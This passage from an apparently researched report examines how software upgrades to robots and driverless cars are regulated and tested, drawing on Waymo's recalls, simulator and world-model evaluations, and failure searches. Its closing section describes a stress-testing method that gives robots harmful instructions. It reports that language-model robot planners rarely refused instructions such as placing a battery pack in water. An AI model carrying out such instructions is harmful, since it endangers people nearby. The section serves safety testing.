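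Under the directive, then, a company may have to pay for an injury that a hasty upgrade caused, and also for one that a delayed safety upgrade would have prevented. These are the two errors that divide the first two policies. The company doesn't have to pay merely because a better version exists, since under Article 7(3) a later improvement alone doesn't make the older product defective.

The test records also matter in court. If an injured person has a plausible case, a judge can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and a maker that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. Following an approved change plan is not a defence in itself, but it produces the records that a careful company would want to show.

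A robot sold in 2024 stays under the 1985 directive after an ordinary upgrade. But the preamble to the new directive treats a substantially modified product as newly marketed when it is modified, so a large enough upgrade in 2027 could bring that robot under the new rules.

### What robot standards require after a software change

ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, concentrates on safety functions such as the emergency stop and speed monitoring. The maker has to verify these functions and protect their settings from unauthorised changes. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a workplace, assesses the risks of the whole installation, and a change that affects those risks requires revisiting the assessment.

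For learned software, the standard has no procedure for comparing a retrained policy with its predecessor, no limit on regressions, and no rule on how many robots should receive a new version first. A new grasping policy could fail twice as often as the old one without any change to a safety function.

ISO 13482 covers robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, and the revision extends the standard to service robots. The 2014 edition requires makers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, which is closer to the problem of learned policies. But this requirement applies to a robot's design, and a maker still has to work out how to show that version 12 meets it as well as version 11 did.

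Balancing robots fit these standards badly, because cutting the power may make them fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, the maker of a factory humanoid has no dedicated international standard to retest an upgrade against. China published a framework for humanoid and embodied AI standards in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. It mainly sets out the standards that committees should write, so it doesn't set pass criteria for an upgrade either.

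### What an approved process can let through

An approved process depends on its tests, and even good tests sometimes pass a bad upgrade. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a company's candidate upgrades have a serious fault, and that its approved tests catch 90% of those while passing every sound one. Then 2 in every 82 releases are faulty, or about 2.4%. Over forty releases, the chance of at least one faulty release is about 63%, even if the company follows its approved process exactly.

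The risk grows if engineers use the same test set repeatedly. A team that tries twenty retrained models and releases the one with the best score has partly selected for luck. The FDA recognises this in its guidance and asks makers how they will stop developers from learning too much about the test data. This is difficult for a robot with a small set of physical test scenes, because the engineers will have watched it fail in every one.

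A more basic weakness is that someone has to foresee the kind of change. Moon Surgical could name the cautery hook in advance, but the maker of a general-purpose humanoid may not know which skills next year's model will learn. A plan that permits "improved manipulation" is too vague to give the regulator anything to test. The problem is worst for first-time upgrades, because the maker also has no service record to use in setting pass marks.

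Unplanned abilities would also be harder to control in a robot than in the FDA's patient monitor. The monitor's ability to predict instability has little effect until the maker offers it to hospitals. If retraining enables a robot to open doors, however, the robot may open one as soon as an instruction seems to call for it, regardless of what is in the manual. A plan for robots would therefore need a test for things the candidate does that the baseline never did.

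EU law doesn't treat a planned change as substantial, so makers have an incentive to describe their plans broadly. Where a maker assesses itself, there may be nobody to object. Under UN Regulation 156, the maker also makes the initial judgement about whether an update affects the approval. The same conflict of interest weakens impact analysis under UL 4600.

### The regulators' reply

Regulators can fairly answer that reviewing each release wouldn't remove most of these faults. A reviewer would mainly read the company's own test results, and so would usually miss any fault that the tests missed. The review would still take months, during which the old version would stay in service. If agencies spend their limited time on the tests instead, they can improve every later upgrade.

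Regulators can also address the worry about vague plans by refusing to approve them. The FDA asks for specific changes and ties each one to its own test, and if it can't agree on a plan with the maker, it can approve the device without one. More thorough testing can support a broader plan, so a robot maker could begin with a narrow one, perhaps for one perception model, and ask for more once it has a record of upgrades. An unforeseen change goes back to full review, which is slow but no worse than having no plan.

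Advance approval also has legal force that a company's internal rules lack. A company under commercial pressure can lower its own pass mark just before a launch. If the pass mark is part of an FDA authorisation, lowering it is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. Recalls and liability still apply to faults that get through.

I find this reply convincing for narrow, repeated changes such as retraining a detector on more data. It is much weaker for upgrades that give a robot new skills, which a general-purpose robot company most wants to release. There is also little evidence yet on outcomes, since Maestro's plan is recent and the UN's automated driving rules are even newer. Most robots also have no regulator that could approve such a plan, so an American warehouse that wants one for its carts would have to write it into the contract with the maker and pay somebody independent to check it.

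## How often upgrades break what worked

The four policies rest on different assumptions about how often an upgrade breaks something. Validating every release mostly delays improvements if one upgrade in a thousand causes a serious fault, but customers who get upgrades early take a large risk if one in ten does. Public records contain fairly good information about why particular upgrades failed, but almost none about what share of upgrades fail.

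### The FDA's recall count

The best-known figures come from medical devices. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them (7.7%). In 192 of those cases (79%), the maker had introduced the defect by changing the software after the device first went on sale.

The 79% is the share of software recalls that began with a change, not the chance that a change goes wrong. A device has one first release but may have dozens of updates. Suppose the first release has a 10% chance of a fault that leads to a recall, and each of 20 later updates has a 2% chance. On average, the first release causes 0.1 recalls and the updates together cause 0.4. Updates then account for 80% of recalls, although each is a fifth as likely as the first release to cause one. The share would also be 80% if the device had only four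 updates, each as risky as the first release.

The 192 recalls also aren't all regressions, since the count includes defects in newly added functions. And the devices date from the 1990s, when engineers wrote nearly all such software by hand. Still, the count suggests that a maker that tested its first version thoroughly and its later changes lightly would have done too little testing on the changes that introduced most of the defects behind software recalls.

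Newer counts tend not to measure how often upgrades break what worked. China's count of over-the-air recalls, for instance, shows how carmakers repaired the cars, not what caused the defects. Individual cases are therefore more informative, and Waymo's is the best documented.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because some had stopped or slowed for such a bus and then driven on too early. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to one release:

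1. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that was in the way of one would move.
2. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a changed method for predicting what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
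4. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, which took it past the bus.

The courtesy feature became dangerous because its inputs changed. Supporters of full validation worry about this kind of side effect. Impact analysis would not have narrowed the testing much, because nearly everything a driverless car does in traffic depends on its predictions about other road users.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out, which Waymo later identified as the first known event. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo tested it and installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November. The new software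 no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The full repair therefore came eight weeks after the first known event. Tesla began repairing FSD Beta 10.3 much sooner, but its customers noticed that fault immediately, while a passenger in a Waymo that drives past a bus may not notice anything wrong.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, the notice that opened the agency's first investigation, gives the fleet's distance as about 2 million miles a week. The fleet therefore drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, or 1.5 million miles per citation. At that rate, a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 25 days, on average, to get one citation.

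That makes the fault look very rare, but it may have been common when a car met a stopped school bus. The filing doesn't give the number of those encounters. Citations also undercount the events, since the first known one didn't lead to a citation. Waymo says every release candidate goes through its twelve-criterion review, so this one presumably passed.

Some of the passes may not have been regressions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in that city since May, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo, notes that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November. The total of 25 is about twice the number of citations that Waymo attributes to the fault. Passes without a citation probably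 explain some of the difference, but other causes may too.

### What happened after the fix

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software.

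That excuse doesn't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every affected car had the new version. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, where two Waymo cars spent four hours in tests. School Transportation News reports two or three more violations after those tests.

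By mid-January the district's total was 24: 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next two, which included the winter holidays. This fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but the numbers are too small to establish it.

The incident on 12 January had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and correctly stopped before any other car did. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out.

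Here the software stopped the car and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. This would have happened even if the November fix worked perfectly. A count of cars passing buses therefore doesn't measure how often the August fault recurred, and a company that tracked only that count could not tell whether its fix had worked.

Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, Shepardson reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. A pause would have removed most of the risk to Austin's pupils while engineers worked, but it would have reduced service by several hours a day.

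In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

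Whether a majority of incidents after the fix means the fix failed depends on how long NHTSA counted. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that cars passed 15 buses in the two months before the fix and 20 in the six months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by more than half. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging if it lasts, but schools were closed for part of that time and passing a bus doesn't always lead to a citation.

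At best, the repair reduced the problem without ending it. This matters because the case for early release depends on companies being able to fix faults quickly. Waymo wrote and installed its fix within a few weeks of finding the cause, but the total harm from a faulty release depends on how long the behaviour continues.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said construction, among other things, can be different on freeways. The company therefore knew about the hazard before it launched the service.

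On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day. The recall that followed in June covers 3,871 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

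According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put a sensible aim above a more important one. In the school-bus case, it put clearing the way for a bus above staying stopped.

On 16 June, Waymo began installing an update that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

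The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates.

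Also on 6 November, Waymo changed the cars' approved operating domain to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, bringing the total since 1 October to 11 incidents, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. The report doesn't explain why the limit failed, but a partial limit, unlike keeping the cars off freeways entirely, presumably works only if the company knows where the closures are.

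California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were in the zones the cars had entered. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections Waymo made following May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

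Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It had no software fix ready, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

It's hard to judge how much the June update helped because the public accounts don't give the freeway mileage. The June filing lists 13 entries over about five weeks in spring, and Waymo reported 11 over about six weeks in autumn. But Waymo had expanded its California service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. If the cars drove twice as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half, but if the distance hardly changed, the update achieved little.

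### Regressions and older faults

Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 had rather different origins.

| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Release that caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 20 August 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | None named |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | None named |
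| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None reported |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded poorly to people directing traffic by hand | None reported |

Only the school-bus recall is clearly a regression, and even that conclusion relies on Waymo's own analysis. The company told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. This answers Koopman's open question about whether the fault was new that autumn, although the Atlanta count leaves some doubt about whether the release explains every pass.

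The June freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo doesn't blame any one release. For most of that time, its cars carried no paying passengers on freeways. The recall isn't an example of an upgrade breaking something that worked, because the earlier versions had never handled freeway construction well enough. The cars encountered it after Waymo widened their operating domain.

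Widening the operating domain still counts as an upgrade, but comparing the candidate with the baseline would not have found the construction-zone weakness. If both versions drive into the zone, the comparison shows no regression, so the team needs a separate test with an absolute pass mark. Comparing the two versions was the right method for the school-bus fault, provided that the tests included a stopped bus and enough traffic around it to trigger the new predictions.

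The flooded-road recall also concerns behaviour that Waymo doesn't attribute to a single release. The recall came after floodwater swept away an empty car in San Antonio in April 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

The figure of one recall in five isn't comparable to the FDA's 79%, because the FDA separated a device's original software from later changes. Waymo changes its software so often that little of the original version may be left, and almost any fault entered through some change. For a robot like that, it is more useful to ask whether an earlier version handled the same situation safely.

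### Crashes and injuries

Neither the school-bus fault nor the closed-lane fault is known to have caused a collision. Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions resulted from the school-bus behaviour, and that the autumn freeway entries caused no collisions or injuries. The June filing mentions none either. The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view.

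None of the 24 passes in Austin led to a collision, but by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for test mileage, a sample that small can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 12% per pass. The true risk was probably far lower because, as Waymo points out, the cars' sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while they passed the buses. A system that checked only for collisions would still have approved these manoeuvres, though some of the danger was to children who might have stepped out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop.

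Waymo's overall record is much better than these cases suggest. In December 2025 the company said that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Rivers notes that by autumn 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

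If the rate has fallen across many releases, most of those releases probably did no serious damage, and together they may have prevented many crashes. This is the best evidence in the Waymo record for releasing upgrades quickly. But Waymo tests each release before sending it out, so its record is weak evidence about untested upgrades.

However, cars meet stopped school buses on a tiny fraction of their miles, so even if the cars became much worse at handling them, the overall injury rate would barely change. Injury statistics also don't count the times a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

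A comparison with human drivers near school buses would be fairer, but Austin's figures aren't enough to make one. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and Waymo had received 24. Waymo's cars are a small part of Austin's traffic, and nobody can say which did better without knowing how often they and other cars met a stopped bus.

Austin's police noted that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second that semester. Waymo received 24, though the comparison is harsh because a fleet drives much further than one person. It is more useful for showing how faults get corrected, since a fine may change one driver's habits within days, but every Waymo keeps the fault until the company finds the cause and changes the software.

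### A vacuum cleaner and a Mars lander

Upgrades have broken simpler robots too. In early 2021 iRobot updated its Roomba i7 and s9 vacuum cleaners, and some owners complained that the robots then wandered in circles, bumped into furniture or couldn't find their charging docks. iRobot acknowledged the problem and warned that a fix would take several weeks to reach everyone. This was a regression, because the robots could clean a room and return to their docks before the update. It was mostly harmless and would never appear in a count of recalls, but the same loss of navigation in a heavy warehouse cart could injure someone.

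A small software change ended the working life of NASA's Viking 1 lander, a stationary robot with a sampling arm that had operated on Mars since July 1976. In November 1982 controllers sent it new software to charge its ageing batteries better. The commands accidentally overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact.

The change to Viking's battery charging disabled communication, much as a change to Waymo's predictions disrupted the response to school buses. Waymo could send another update, but the Viking controllers had lost the link they needed to send one. An upgrade can also break the network connection of a robot on Earth, although someone can usually connect to it by cable.

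### The upgrades that nobody counts

All these cases became public because something went wrong. An upgrade that works produces no recall, citation or complaint, and companies have little reason to report that it caused no problems. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo traced one recall to a particular release. If it made 20 releases in that time, 5% of them caused a regression serious enough for a recall. If it made 100, the figure is 1%. The recall filings don't give the number of releases. In the earlier example that weighed delay against risk, 5% was the highest acceptable chance of a serious fault, so the choice between testing first and releasing at once could depend on the number of releases.

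The count of failures is also incomplete, and some of the school-bus violations might easily have gone unrecorded. Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and they automatically recorded cars that passed illegally. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event, but outside cameras supplied much of the evidence that the problem had continued after the fix. Few warehouses have a comparable system to check how close a cart comes to each worker, so a regression there could last much longer before anyone outside the company learned of it.

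## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in the field

Waymo tests each release before deploying it, but the school-bus fault still reached the road. A single fault can't show how reliably a good test result predicts good behaviour in the field. Robot-arm researchers have measured this more directly by running the same policies in a simulator and on real robots and comparing the scores.

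### How researchers check a simulator

The simplest measure is the error in predicted success. *PiL-World* (2026) defines it as the absolute difference between the success rate in imagined runs and the rate on the real robot. If a simulator predicts 70% and the robot achieves 82%, the error is 12 percentage points.

A team choosing between two versions mostly needs to know which is better, and a simulator that marks everything 12 points too low can still answer that. Rank correlation measures whether the simulator puts policies in the right order. For n policies, let d be the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank. Then

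ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of a poor result. In real tests with altered lighting and image quality, the order of five learned policies from best to worst was GR00T N1.7, π0.5, π0, GR00T N1.6 and π0-FAST. The VLA-Arena simulator put them in the order π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, GR00T N1.7 and GR00T N1.6, which placed the best real-world performer fourth and the worst second. Σd² is 20, so ρ is exactly 0.

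Researchers also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line, but it can vary widely when the policies are about equally good. Rank correlation penalises a swap between policies that score 80% and 79% as much as a swap between policies that score 80% and 30%. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across all policies.

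Suppose three versions succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time in reality. If the simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, the gaps are 5, 5 and 0 points, and the MMRV, which averages them, is 0.033. If it swaps the last two, the gaps are 0, 35 and 35 points, and the MMRV is 0.233.

By design, MMRV gives only a small penalty for ranking two versions wrongly when their real success rates are close. This suits research but not upgrades. If an upgrade lowers success from 95% to 92%, failures rise by 60%, but a simulator that ranked the new version higher would have an MMRV of only 0.03 for that pair.

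### Physics simulators

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, the starting point for most later work. It takes policies trained on real data and tests them in simulated copies of real test scenes. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the arm followed the recorded path. To make the scene look right, they put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto them.

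For six policy checkpoints on a Google robot, success in SIMPLER's simulations had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with success on the real robot. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is lower when a test ranks policies more accurately, was 0.056. An easier check, which measures how closely a policy reproduces recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

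SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before researchers tested for it on a real robot. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in simulation when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy.

The ranking task was fairly easy, though, because some of the gaps between the six checkpoints were large. One checkpoint came from the beginning of training and another from 15% of the way through. SIMPLER did much worse in the 2026 comparison, which tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects.

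| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no tests with new objects) | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The tasks had changed as well as the policies, and the real ranking is noisy because it rests on five real runs per policy, task and type of change. Even so, a company can't check its simulator once and then trust it for every later upgrade. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

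The same data are more encouraging for upgrades than the averages are. In the real tests, GR00T N1.7 beat its predecessor, N1.6, and π0.5 beat its predecessor, π0, under every type of change. The simulators also ranked the newer version higher in all 22 comparisons. Their mistakes were all between policies from different families or between variants of π0. However, a simulator that always ranked newer models higher would have scored just as well on the upgrades, so the data don't show whether these simulators would detect an upgrade that made a robot worse.

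A company may care more about how a robot performs in one particular building than about its average over many. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a room into a simulated copy, with less than 20 minutes of human work. It compared six real scenes with their copies, using 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each policy per task. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

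PolaRiS tests a modified copy of the policy that would ship. Jain and colleagues first fine-tune each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations so that it can handle the simulator's visuals. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. But the extra training could remove a fault or add one, and too much of it makes the forecast worse. The company therefore still has to test the unmodified release on hardware.

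Automation can make those hardware tests cheaper. *AutoEval* (2025) describes real robot arms that run their own trials. The results matched those of human-run tests more closely than SIMPLER's did.

### Testing in generated video

Physics simulators need a model of every object and handle liquids, cloth and people badly. A *world model* avoids these problems by generating video of what would happen next. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. Given one image from each of the robot's four cameras, the model generates the frames that should follow from the policy's movements. The policy reacts to those frames, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the task succeeded.

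The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the study. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and recreated those scenes physically. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that toys would reduce performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. Across these conditions, the MMRV was 0.06 and the Pearson correlation was 0.86.

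The Veo evaluation is close to what an upgrade test needs, because its eight policies were versions of one system. But eight seconds is short for most jobs, and Veo renders contact and small objects poorly. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983. The second figure comes from 540 evaluations of six policies, but the world model received each policy's sequence of actions. The policy didn't have to react to generated images, so errors in the video couldn't affect its actions.

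Many world models have the opposite bias from Veo and predict success too often, probably because they have mostly seen robots succeed. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the world model shows it lifting the carton perfectly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to successful movements, ran the changed versions to find out which failed, and used a world model to score them. The model rated about 80% of 484 failures as likely successes, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance.

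Training the model on such spoiled movements cut the figure to between 30% and 43%. On a real arm, the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33%. In the simulated tests, however, the retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%.

A high correlation can hide this bias. Suppose the old version of a policy really succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 80%, and the world model predicts success for every real success and for 80% of real failures. It then predicts success rates of 98% and 96%. The order is correct, but a ten-point drop now looks like a two-point drop, which a team might dismiss as noise. A company that uses a world model to decide whether to release an upgrade therefore needs to check the model against known failures on its own robots. Checking it against another simulator isn't enough. *DreamTrue* (2026) relied on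 such a check when it reported cutting the error in predicted success from 12.92 to 7.08 points.

### Searching for failures

All these studies measure average success on tests that somebody chose. If a robot passes 95 of 100 such tests, its engineers learn about only five failures. A failure search instead uses the results so far to decide what to test next.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, applies this to a simulated arm that picks up an object and puts it down. The search varies eight conditions, including the object's friction, mass and size and the number of obstacles nearby, in two stages:

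1. It spreads 20,000 runs evenly over the possible conditions, half of them on each of two arms. For the main numerical conditions, the sampling method divides each range into equal slices and draws once from each, so it leaves no part of a range untested.
2. For each numerical condition, it finds the range in which one of the arms succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time, and runs 10,000 more tests there. Tests that nearly always pass or nearly always fail add little information.

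The whole search took under 14 hours on one workstation. It produced a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't fit the formula.) A team could run the same search on the baseline and the candidate and compare the boundaries. If the candidate needs more friction to hold a 1-kilogram object, it has regressed, even if its average success has risen.

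With the first stage alone, Kim's risk model gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one 75.4% of the time. Adding the second stage's tests raised this only slightly, to 78.0%. The search also can't find a failure that depends on anything outside its eight conditions, such as a person reaching into the workspace.

All of this was done in simulation, which is a more serious limit. Kim plans 500 runs on a real arm to check whether the boundary is in the right place. The search also used a hand-written controller. When Kim tested seven learned policies in 68 simulated scenarios, all seven scored zero, while the hand-written controller passed every scenario. One of the seven, a fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on the LIBERO benchmark.

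Kim concludes that academic benchmarks don't predict readiness for industry. That may be right, but the zero scores could also come from a mismatch between the policies and the test software. For example, the fine-tuned GR00T model uses two cameras, and Kim describes only one in the test setup. The hand-written controller's perfect score doesn't rule out a mismatch, because that controller may get the object's position directly from the simulator. The same model had opposite results in two simulators, and only tests on a real arm could show which result was more accurate.

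ROBOGATE's promotion gate also has a gap, because it sets no minimum cycle time. It requires at least 92% success, no collisions, and a cycle time of at most 1.1 times the baseline's, so the warehouse arm that sped up after retraining could pass.

Choromanski and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure and checked some of the results on a real robot. They generated scenes containing a hazard and used a language model to keep only those in which the danger was ambiguous and depended on both the picture and the request. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They present these as examples, so nobody knows how many of the predicted dangers were false alarms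 or how many real ones the search missed.

### Testing for things the robot could not do before

Engineers add a test to a regression suite because the robot already does a job, or because it once failed at one. If no earlier version could open a medicine cabinet, the suite probably has no test for opening one, so a candidate version that gains this ability can still pass every test.

A robot's abilities can increase sharply from one model to the next. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models control a real two-armed robot on tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. A company that upgrades its robot's planner from one such model to the next may get a robot that can do many things nobody has tested.

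To look for new abilities, evaluators can list tasks that the baseline fails and that would matter if the robot could do them, such as opening doors or handling knives. They then test both versions on these tasks, in simulation or with harmless props. For each task that only the new version can do, they also give it harmful instructions involving that task, and score separately whether the robot refuses and whether it could have carried them out.

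The separate scores matter because a test of refusals alone can miss the change. The chance that a harmful instruction ends in harm is roughly the chance that the robot attempts it multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a planner refuses 5% of the time both before and after an upgrade, but its success at the movement rises from 10% to 43%. Harmful outcomes then rise from 9.5% of trials to about 41%. These figures are illustrative, but the rise in success is as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

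Refusals of harmful instructions are rare. Leet and colleagues gave six models four harmful instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll, but no model refused more than once in 20 trials when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium battery pack in water.

The best-known benchmark in this area is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced its second version, which tests whether a model can judge how likely and how severe an injury is, stay within a particular robot's physical limits, and spot danger developing in a video. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and smaller, faster models typically did worse than larger ones. Both findings matter for robots, which have to work from camera images and often have to respond quickly. According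 to *ARC* (2026), Google added a part called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

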